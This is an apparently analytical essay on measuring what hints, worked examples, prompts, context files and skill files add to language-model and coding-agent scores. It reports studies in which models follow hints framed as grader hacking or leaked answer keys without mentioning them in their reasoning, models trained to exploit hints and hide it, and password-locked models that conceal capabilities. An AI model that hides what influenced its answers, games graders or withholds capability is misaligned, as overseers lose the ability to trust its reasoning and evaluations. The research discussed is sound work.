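Reliance is the same in every column. Hints that are exactly as accurate as the model produce no gain, however closely the model follows them. Agents can likewise follow an instruction file without solving more tasks. When every hint is right, the normalized gain equals s, and this is the only case in which it measures reliance directly.

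In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave two older models right hints, wrong hints and no hints on problems without answer options. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o scored 17.5% without a hint. A line presenting the right answer as "restricted data" raised its score to 70.8%, and the same line with a wrong answer lowered it to 10.0%. By the formula above, GPT-4o adopted about 65% of the right hints and 43% of the wrong ones. The raw changes, a gain of 53 points and a loss of 7.5, exaggerate this difference because GPT-4o had only 17.5 points to lose.

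Gemini 2 Flash's reported scores on AIME may understate the effect of wrong hints. When the hint cited a professor, the model's score fell from 68.5% to 62.9%, but Marioriyad and colleagues scored only the replies that followed the required format, and the share of such replies fell from 73% to 35%. Out of all 100 problems, the number with a correct, properly formatted answer fell from 50 to 22.

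Measuring what hints add requires a condition without hints, because comparing right hints with wrong ones doesn't show whether the right ones help. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) tested hints about the roles of objects in pictures. The model Qwen3 scored about 5 points higher with hints that kept the roles in the question than with hints that swapped them. But hints that kept the roles lowered accuracy by 0.7 points compared with no hints, and swapped hints lowered it by 5.7, so the 5-point difference came from the harm done by the swapped hints.

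### Answer switches and mentions of the hint

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers would like to use it to monitor what influences the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether the chain of thought mentions hints that the model has used. They asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, they counted the hint as having influenced the model and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

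They used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same six types on 12 open models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives Young's versions, with "B" as the hinted option.

| Hint type | What the prompt contained | Switches to the hint | Mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unethical information | Unauthorized access to the answer key shows B | 3,232 | 79.4% |
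| Grader hacking | The automated grader expects B | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags labelled "answer key" contain B | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Consistency | The model itself chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted answer is always the first option | 186 | – |

Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

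Because answers vary from run to run, some switches to the hinted option happen by chance. Chen, Benton and colleagues therefore divided the mention rate by a factor α between 0 and 1. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a correction for answers flipped by chance. Switches to unhinted options suggest how large the correction should be. Suppose a model's unaided answers differ from the hint on 100 four-option questions. With the hint, 30 answers switch to the hinted option and 8 switch to the other two options, about 4 to each. Perhaps 4 of the 30 switches to the hinted option also happened by chance, which makes α 26/30. If the model mentions the hint in 9 of the 30 cases, the corrected mention rate is 9/26, or 35%, instead of 30%.

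Young's mention rate has no such correction. The visual-pattern hint, which adds no text, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Only 186 of about 6,000 runs with that hint switched to the hinted answer. If the same number of switches under each of the other hints happened by chance, the mention rate would rise from 36% to about 50% for consistency hints and from 79% to 84% for unethical information, and the gap would shrink from 44 points to about 35. This estimate is approximate because moving an option to first place may itself make the model more or less likely to choose it. Young also ran each question only once without a hint and compared that answer with all six hinted runs, so one chance answer in the run without a hint could produce several false switches.

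The models mentioned the hint in 70% of cases on average across the five text hints, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, mentioned it in 75% of cases in this study and 39% in the other. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and the criteria for a mention may also have differed.

The criteria alone can change the result a lot. The 70% came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted matching keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 83% for the same answers. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 54% and 97%, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that they agreed barely more often than chance. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" passes a keyword test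 whether or not the hint influenced its answer.

An evaluator who reads only the final answers can miss most of the cases where a model acknowledges a hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), hints influenced models in 10,506 cases. The models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning in 55% of those cases, and nowhere in 12%.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. They sampled many explanations per question and measured how often at least one out of k mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, the rate approached 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

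The 90% is not very reassuring. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, by the same arithmetic that inflates pass@k, but someone who read only one explanation would usually miss the hint. The criticism's stronger point is that an explanation can affect the answer without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that did not mention the hint and replaced them with three dots, and in many of their settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases.

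This dispute is about disclosure, whereas reliance is measured by how often a model switches its answer to the hint, whatever it writes about the switch. In Young's study, the average share of hinted runs that switched to the hint ranged from 20% to 45% across models. Disclosure and reliance can also change independently. When Luo and colleagues told two models to ignore the user's opinion, the mention score fell from 0.23 to 0.02 for one and from 0.12 to 0 for the other. That score covers only answers that still switched, so it doesn't measure whether the instruction made the models rely less on the hint.

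### Why the switch rate is a rough measure

A hint changes a model's answer only if it pushes the model far enough to prefer a different option. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separates the model's margin, which is log P(true answer) − log P(false answer) before the hint, from the push, which is how much the hint lowers that margin. Suppose one model has a margin of 3 and a push of 2, and another has a margin of 1 and a push of 1.5. Only the second model switches, although the hint moved it less.

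One study tested 56 open models on questions where each model initially preferred the true answer. A false claim attributed to an expert flipped 55% of answers, and one from a user who was "very unsure" flipped 17%. Placebo prompts that supplied a similar social setting but endorsed no answer, such as a user claiming to be a professor, flipped fewer than 1%, so the effect required a suggested answer.

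Running each condition many times can reveal a hint's effect even when the most common answer stays the same. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) ran three small models 200 to 500 times per question and condition, with hints attributed to a professor, a friend or a dog. For a given source, the average shift in log-odds was nearly the same whether the hinted answer started with a probability of 10% or 90%. A rise of 2 in log-odds increases a 10% probability to 45%, but a 90% probability only to about 99%. The switch rate therefore depends on how uncertain the model was, even when the hint shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every question.

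Hints from the dog influenced the models about as much as hints from the friend. In the two models for which Guo and colleagues give this figure, the dog's hints raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average. Stated reliability also had little effect on those two models. A source that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions provides no information, but its hints still made the suggested answer more likely. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.9, but it increased by only 1.5 in one model and 0.4 in the other. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds by 0.44 on average, enough to turn a 25% chance into about 34%. All three models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, so larger ones may weigh sources better.

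*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses a related design to test frontier models. The model answers, a user objects, and the model answers again. The control condition removes only the user's objection. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time even without an objection.

Changing an answer under pressure can also be right. When a fairly confident user disagreed about an arithmetic result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, and it often redid the calculation. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers about 17 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing new work. A plain switch rate does not distinguish these behaviours.

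The wording of the objection changed which models looked most pliable. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models twice, once with users who asserted the opposite answer and once with users who only questioned the model's answer. When the models stated their moral judgements in free replies, the two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.01). When they had to answer yes or no, the correlation rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how Huang and Zhang handled the models' growing tendency to say "no" under pressure.

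### Worked examples with random labels

Worked examples usually raise scores, and an obvious explanation is that the model learns from them which answer goes with which kind of input. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this by replacing the answers in the examples with random ones, so a film review might be labelled "positive" or "negative" regardless of what it said. They tested 6 language models, up to the original GPT-3, each with two methods of prediction, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt usually had 16 examples.

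Correct examples clearly beat no examples for most models. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. In the terms used for placebo passages, the difference between correct and random labels (A − P) was small, and most of the gain was the difference between random labels and no examples (P − U).

With two possible labels, about half of randomly assigned labels will be right, so Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type they reported, the examples still kept 92% to 100% of their benefit. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance dropped by almost 10%. A model that had learned the pairing from these examples would have done much worse than one given no examples.

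Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups compared. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. The models could already tell a positive review from a negative one, so most of the gain came from eliciting an ability they already had.

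In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were marked negative and negative ones positive. Small models mostly kept using the labels in their ordinary sense. The largest models followed the reversed examples, even though these contradicted what they already knew, and scored below chance against the true labels. Wrong labels mislead such models instead of acting as a placebo, so a comparison with them can make correct examples look more informative than they are.

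### Password-locked models

We can call a gain "elicitation" only if we have evidence that the model already had the capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs the task well with the prompt it was given. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. In the paper's example, the task is translating single French words into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

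With an ordinary model, nobody knows whether a better prompt exists. Greenblatt's team got around this by hiding a capability themselves. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by further training without the password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so

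share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (password score − locked score).

This measure resembles the normalized gain, but it uses the model's known ability as the maximum instead of a perfect score. If a locked model scores 10% without the password, 50% with it, and 46% after elicitation, the procedure has recovered 90% of the hidden performance.

On tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics problems, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to program from one solution, so most of the improvement must have come from capability it already had. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less information about how to behave. Examples from one subject also restored performance in others.

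The quality of the solutions mattered. When they came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below its own score with the password. An evaluator without the password would have mistaken the lower score for the model's true ability. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should not have recovered any hidden ability. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so a small part of the measured recovery may not come from good examples.

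Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, recovered most of the hidden performance on code. It worked poorly on mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

Elicitation failures that arise naturally may be harder to fix. The researchers trained the hidden skill before locking it, which probably made it easier to recover. In a toy experiment, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

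### Under-prompted baselines

Better prompting and a better scaffold can raise a model's score as much as many resources do. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and feeds results back to it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model scored 33% with little effort to elicit its best performance and 62.2% with a lot. If an evaluator had used the first score as a baseline and then added a manual along with the better scaffold, a useless manual would have seemed to add 29 points.

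Prompting seems to matter less for newer models and simpler tasks, but much of this is a ceiling effect. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared a bare question with a simple prompt to reason in steps. On samples of 100 problems, the prompt raised two earlier models' scores from 86% to 91% and from 88% to 93%. On the full set of 1,317 problems, it raised GPT-5's score from 94.0% to 96.4%. GPT-5 gained about half as many points, but the prompt removed 39% of its errors, similar to the 36% and 42% removed for the earlier models. However, a more elaborate prompt that had added 7 and 9 points for the earlier models added nothing for GPT-5.

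A scaffold can also supply ability instead of drawing it out. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones. The gains were large but shrank as the weaker model improved. Some scaffolds contained programs that solved the problems by fixed rules, so they were more like the French dictionary than the request to imitate a translator.

A weakly prompted baseline inflates the gain credited to a resource because the resource often does some of the prompting too. A document may show the expected format, for instance. Here are invented scores for one model:

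| | Plain prompt | Tuned prompt | Gain from tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the document | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| With the document | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| Gain from the document | 20 | 11 | |

The document adds 20 points for someone who would otherwise use the plain prompt and 11 for someone who would write a good one. Comparing the tuned prompt with the document (63) to the plain prompt without it (40) gives a misleading gain of 23 points. Developers can easily make this mistake, since they will naturally spend weeks improving the system that includes the new resource and run the old one as it is.

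Effort can also differ between models. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the evaluation group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. It treats the results as lower bounds on what the models can do, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes scores from its single simple scaffold in much the same way. But the difference between two lower bounds can overstate or understate the true gain. If better prompting would raise the unaided score by 12 points and the aided score by 3, the measured gain is 9 points too high. With those numbers reversed, it is 9 points too low.

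Researchers should tune the prompts for both conditions with the same budget, on questions kept out of the test, and publish both prompts. If they can tune only one, they should tune the baseline, so that any remaining gain is hard to attribute to a neglected baseline prompt.

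## Context files for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to complete a task. Many developers now add a context file to their projects, a short document that explains how the project is laid out, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. The file is usually called AGENTS.md. Anthropic's Claude Code calls it CLAUDE.md and reads it at the start of every session (*Cortex*, 2026). More than 60,000 repositories (project folders with their history) have an AGENTS.md (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). A context file covers one project, whereas a skill file describes how to do a class of tasks.

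To get an unaided score, an evaluator deletes the context file and leaves everything else in place. In this baseline, the agent can still read the code, the README and any other documentation, which may contain the same information as the deleted file.

### Success with and without the file

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar tested four models inside the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026). They built a benchmark, CTXBENCH, from 138 past issues in 12 Python repositories whose developers had written a context file. Each model attempted every task with no context file, with the developers' file, and with a file generated by a language model. Tests hidden from the agent checked whether its code worked.

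| CTXBENCH, % of tasks solved | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

The developers' files added 2.4 points on average (p = 0.21), or 13 more tasks solved in 552 attempts. Qwen3, the weakest model, solved 11 more tasks with the file, while Sonnet 4.5 solved 4 fewer. Generated files lowered the average by about 2 points on CTXBENCH and 0.5 points on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older set of bug fixes in popular repositories. They also raised costs by 20% on one benchmark and 23% on the other, while the developers' files raised costs by up to 19%.

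### Instructions followed, tasks still unsolved

The context files affected how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. These figures compare different projects, and a project whose file mentions uv probably needs uv anyway. But on the same tasks, agents with a context file also ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the repository's own tools than agents without one. GPT-5.2 also used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens.

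Little of this extra work led to more solved tasks. Three of the four models included an overview of the codebase in nearly all the context files they generated, but agents took about as many steps to reach a file that the real fix had changed as they did without the context files. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, partly because it searched for the context file and read it several times, even though the text was already in its prompt.

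Relying on hints can fail to raise a model's score because the correct answers it loses cancel those it gains. Context files may fail instead because they describe how to work on a project, while the agent's mistakes lie elsewhere. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) examined four failures in which the agent's code came close to passing. In one, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. In another, the agent built the right optimisation but introduced a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not facts about the repository. Four cases are too few to establish how common this is, but no ordinary context file would have fixed these failures.

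A context file can also do what its author wanted without affecting the score. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gave agents projects in which all the existing code followed one data format and asked for the opposite format in the context file. Agents adopted the requested format in 60 of 60 runs with the rule and in none of 60 without it. In a companion experiment with the same formats, 238 of 240 runs passed the hidden tests, whatever guidance the agent had. The pass rate was too close to 100% to show a benefit, but a developer who cared about the format would still have wanted the rule.

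The same tendency to follow the file does harm when the file is out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 projects in which the context file specified one convention and the code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices, and 89.4% of tests passed. Adding a sentence to the user's instructions that gave the existing code priority raised the pass rate to 100%. This 10.6-point gain measures the effect of the added sentence, but measuring the harm from the stale file itself would require a condition without the file.

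However, agents don't follow every instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked real commits against the context files in force at the time and found a sharp split between instructions that agents followed consistently and those they never followed. The agents may have done some of what they were told even without the instructions.

### Why cost went up in one study and down in another

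Lulla's team found savings, whereas Gloaguen's found extra cost. They ran Codex on 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, with and without AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. They checked 50 of the outputs for trivial or aborted work but did not test whether the code was correct, so part of the saving could come from Codex doing less.

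The two studies also measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues measured cost in money, which includes the cost of the text the model reads. In the data from Lulla and colleagues, the median total number of tokens was about 1% higher with the file. Khatri suggests the studies disagree because one used Codex and the other Claude models, but Gloaguen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models.

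The file's instructions are probably a better explanation. When Gloaguen's team removed the section on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. The file in one of Khatri's repositories gave the opposite kind of advice, warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner. That result covers only five tasks, and on another repository Claude Code took longer with a context file.

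### What the null result excludes

A p-value of 0.21 means that if the developers' files had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in five. That is not evidence that the files are useless. If the test was two-sided, the standard error is about 1.9 points and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +6. So the average benefit could plausibly be 5 points, but it is very unlikely to be 10.

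For a single model run once on each task, the smallest gain that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

2.8 × √(d / n),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of tasks whose result differs between the two conditions, in either direction. The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. The square root is the paired standard error from earlier without a small correction.

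| 138 tasks, share with a different result | Standard error | Smallest detectable gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 11 |
| 30% | 4.7 | 13 |

A share of about 20% fits the published p-value if the four models' results are independent. A true gain of 8 points could therefore easily go undetected in one model's row of the CTXBENCH table. Averaging over the four models lowers the smallest detectable gain to about 5 points. Detecting a true gain of 2.4 points for one model would take about 2,700 tasks.

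Even these figures are optimistic when applied to context files in general. The 138 tasks came with only 12 developer-written files, an average of 11.5 tasks per file. If some files are good and others bad, the relevant sample size is closer to 12 than to 138.

Khatri tried to put an upper limit on the benefit of context files. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, with three attempts per task in each of three conditions: no context, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a set of reference pages to consult when needed. Claude Code's success rate was 53.3% without context and 55.6% with AGENTS.md, while Codex's was 58.8% without context and 56.9% with AGENTS.md. Khatri calculated that any difference between conditions is below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex.

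Yet in Khatri's simulations, a study of this size would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. The bounds are much tighter than this would suggest because they come from resampling the observed tasks. The agents solved most of those tasks either every time or never, whatever the condition, so resampling them produces hardly any variation. Resampling also can't account for kinds of task missing from the sample. If a context file turned failure into success on one task in ten, a sample of 15 would contain no such task about 21% of the time. The bounds are best read as descriptive, which is what Khatri calls them. In the simulations, detecting a 10-point effect took 120 to 200 tasks, which agrees with the formula above (157 tasks when the share is 20%).

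Khatri also reran the comparison on four tasks that Codex solved only some of the time, where a context file could raise the success rate. Codex succeeded in 7 of 12 runs without context (58%) and 5 of 12 with AGENTS.md (42%), a difference of only two runs.

Few studies that find no significant effect report how likely they were to detect one. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) does so for one of its comparisons between ways of running a coding agent. With 55 tasks, the comparison had an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. It would have needed about 467 tasks for an 80% chance.

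### Random rules and one unlucky baseline

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They ran Claude Code on 58 bug-fixing tasks, chosen because it had solved each one once or twice in three earlier attempts. It solved 50.0% without a rule file, 63.8% with carefully chosen rules, and 63.8% with a placebo of three files drawn at random from other people's projects. Taken at face value, the whole 13.8-point gain comes from having some rules, regardless of their content. Zhang's team suggests that any structured instructions make the agent work more carefully.

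This is hard to believe because the baseline changed between experiments. In the study's next experiment, the same agent solved 60.3% of the same 58 tasks without rules, 10.3 points more than before. Nothing else had changed, so the two baseline runs are an accidental null test. Measured from 60.3%, the chosen rules and the random rules each add 3.4 points, or two tasks.

No single rule condition differed significantly from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues base their argument on the fact that all seven beat it, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷) if the seven comparisons were independent. But all seven were compared with the same baseline run, so an unluckily low score in that run would make them all look good. Against a baseline of 60.3%, at least three of the seven conditions would have scored worse than no rules. The random files may have matched the chosen ones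 because neither had much effect.

### Redundant files and the Shapley value

Gloaguen's team suspected that generated files mostly repeat what a repository's documentation already says. They generated the files as before, then deleted the rest of the documentation and the example code before the agents started work. Without that material, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The experiment left out Claude Code, and a gain that small could be noise, but the change from lowering success to raising it is what we would expect if the files repeat the documentation.

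Suppose an agent solves 50% of a project's tasks with no documentation. The README and AGENTS.md both explain how to run the tests, and either one alone raises the score to 60%. With both, the score is still 60%. Adding or removing one file while the other is present therefore doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 10 points. Removing only one file at a time could wrongly suggest that both are worthless.

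Measuring each resource by removing it while the others stay is called leave-one-out. The Shapley value, which *TokenShapley* (2025) traces to a 1953 paper by Shapley in game theory, instead averages over many baselines. For resource i among n resources, it is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every subset of the other resources, |S| is the number of resources in it, and v(S) is the score with only those resources. Each difference in the second bracket is a with-versus-without score. The weights give the same result as adding the resources one at a time in every possible order and averaging what i adds when its turn comes.

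Two files can be added in two orders. AGENTS.md adds 10 points if it is added first and 0 if it is added after the README, so its Shapley value is 5. The README's value is also 5, and the two sum to the full 10 points. The table compares this case with one in which each file holds half of the instructions and the agent needs both halves.

| Measured contribution of AGENTS.md | Same fact in both files | Half the instructions in each |
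| --- | --- | --- |
| Added when there is no README | 10 | 0 |
| Removed while the README stays | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley value is the same in both columns, although deleting a file is safe in one case and loses the whole benefit in the other. It divides credit fairly between the files, but a developer deciding whether to delete AGENTS.md needs the leave-one-out figure for the current repository.

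Partial overlap works the same way. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cooperating agents, A, B and C, with Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 and leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. These figures are consistent with a team score of 14 in which B could have earned all 14 points alone and A could have earned 6 alone.

Under either measure, deleting every document with a low value can remove useful facts. Leave-one-out gives every copy of a repeated fact a value of zero, so deleting all the zero-value documents deletes the fact. Shapley values shrink as the number of copies grows, a bias that *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) demonstrates with clusters of similar training examples. If a fact worth 10 points appears in ten documents, each gets 1 point, less than a document with a unique fact worth 2. The safe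 procedure is to delete one document at a time and measure again after each deletion.

Leave-one-out effects also need not add up to the effect of the whole file. On CTXBENCH, GPT-5.2 solved 90 tasks without a context file and 94 with a generated one. It solved 92 with only the testing section removed, 86 with only the overview removed, and 88 with only the section on tools removed. The three sections appear to contribute 2, 8 and 6 tasks, which totals 16, but the entire file added only 4. None of these changes was significant, so the mismatch may be due entirely to noise, but sections that depend on each other would produce the same pattern.

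Shapley values always add up to the total, but computing them exactly for a file with n sections takes 2ⁿ conditions, while leave-one-out takes n + 1. For a context file with ten sections, that means 1,024 conditions instead of 11, or more than 140,000 runs on 138 tasks. Researchers therefore usually sample only some of the orders in which the sections can be added. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which compared the two methods for choosing which passages to keep in a prompt, describes leave-one-out as reasonable on a small budget but less accurate.

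Deleting a section also shortens the prompt, which can help the agent even if the section was useful. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) separates the effect of losing the content from the effect of a shorter prompt by replacing the deleted text with a placeholder, or placebo. This works only if the placeholder affects the agent through its length alone, so random rules that might make the agent more careful would not be suitable.

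## Skill files and the audit of SkillsBench

A skill file, or skill, is a folder of written instructions for tasks such as building spreadsheets or analysing river levels, often with scripts, templates or reference notes. At the start of a job, the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. It opens the rest if the skill looks relevant. Li and colleagues found about two million skills in public collections, including some that appear in more than one collection.

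Skills added 16.6 points on average on SkillsBench, while developers' context files added 2.4 on CTXBENCH. Part of the difference comes from how Li's team chose the tasks and skills for SkillsBench.

### How SkillsBench works

The first version of SkillsBench appeared in February 2026. The revised version has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science, cybersecurity and office work, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task has written instructions, a sealed computing environment, a reference solution and automatic tests. An agent passes a task only if its output passes every test.

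Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a scaffold such as OpenHands, Claude Code or Codex. Every configuration attempted every task three times without skills and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 runs. To keep answers out of the skills, contributors had to write each skill for a class of problems, and automatic checks rejected any skill that contained the task's file names, constants, commands or expected outputs. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find them itself.

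The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

Reviewers tried each candidate task with and without skills and rejected those that showed no measurable difference. Li and colleagues also took skills only from the top quarter by quality rating. The 16.6 points are therefore the gain from highly rated skills on tasks chosen because skills help with them, which they describe as an optimistic scenario.

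The published gain also measures the effect of offering skills, which is smaller than the effect of using them. On OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the task's skills in 141 of 261 runs (54%). It passed about 69% of those runs. It passed 34% of the others, almost the same as its 33.8% pass rate without skills. If an unopened skill has no effect, the whole 19.0-point gain came from the runs where the model opened the skills, and the average effect in those runs was about 35 points (19.0/0.54).

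*SkillBuffBench* (2026) measures how much agents' scores drop when they have to find the right skill themselves. It runs each task with no skill, with skills that a person picked for the task, and with a whole library from which the agent must choose. The drop is the difference between the last two scores.

### Similar gains from different starting points

The table shows four of the SkillsBench configurations, all on OpenHands.

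| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain | Normalized gain | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6% | 1.31 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1% | 1.79 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 20.5% | 1.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9% | 1.26 |

GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M2.7 gained almost the same number of points from skills. The one-point difference between their gains is well within sampling error, since the 95% interval for each pass rate is about 5 or 6 points either side, even if all 261 runs are treated as independent. Skills removed about a third of GPT-5.5's failures but only a fifth of MiniMax's, because MiniMax had far more failures to begin with. MiniMax's pass rate nearly doubled, so it benefited more by the ratio of the two scores.

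Someone paying for completed tasks would get about the same number of extra completions from either model. The normalized gain suggests that GPT-5.5 makes better use of skills on tasks it would otherwise fail. But MiniMax opened the skills in only 70% of its runs, compared with 92% for GPT-5.5, so part of that difference may be due to MiniMax not reading the skills.

### Self-written skills and the missing length control

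Li and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote themselves. One session studied the task and wrote a skill, and a second session tried to solve the task with it. Scores were lower than without a skill in all three configurations tested, falling from 43.0% to 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 46.8% to 35.5% for GPT-5.5, and from 36.0% to 24.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Bad advice explains some of the failures. In a task about a 3D scan, the self-written skill included a firm instruction to read the coordinates as millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the tests to accept that reading too. But in 10 of 12 runs that Li's team examined from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. An unopened skill can't lower the score much, so if those runs were typical, something else must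 have caused most of the drop for these two models. Missing runs could explain 1 to 3 points of the drop if they were counted as failures.

The clearest success of a self-written skill resulted from a leak. The model wrote the skill in a session that had access to the environment where the tests would run, and the skill listed every page element the tests checked.

SkillsBench has no placebo control for length. Skills add text to the prompt, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from having more context. The self-written skills can't serve as that control, because they were often unread and sometimes wrong.

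Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, ran a proper length control, although with skills written by a model and pasted straight into the prompt. The placebo was a skill about setting up office supplies, with the same layout and almost exactly the same length as the real one. Across 56 data-science tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 66.9% with the placebo and 67.5% with the real skill. The gain splits into

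67.5 − 68.3 = (67.5 − 66.9) + (66.9 − 68.3) = 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8 points,

and none of these differences is statistically significant. Extra text did not help, but neither did the skills, so the experiment can't show how much of a large gain would survive such a control.

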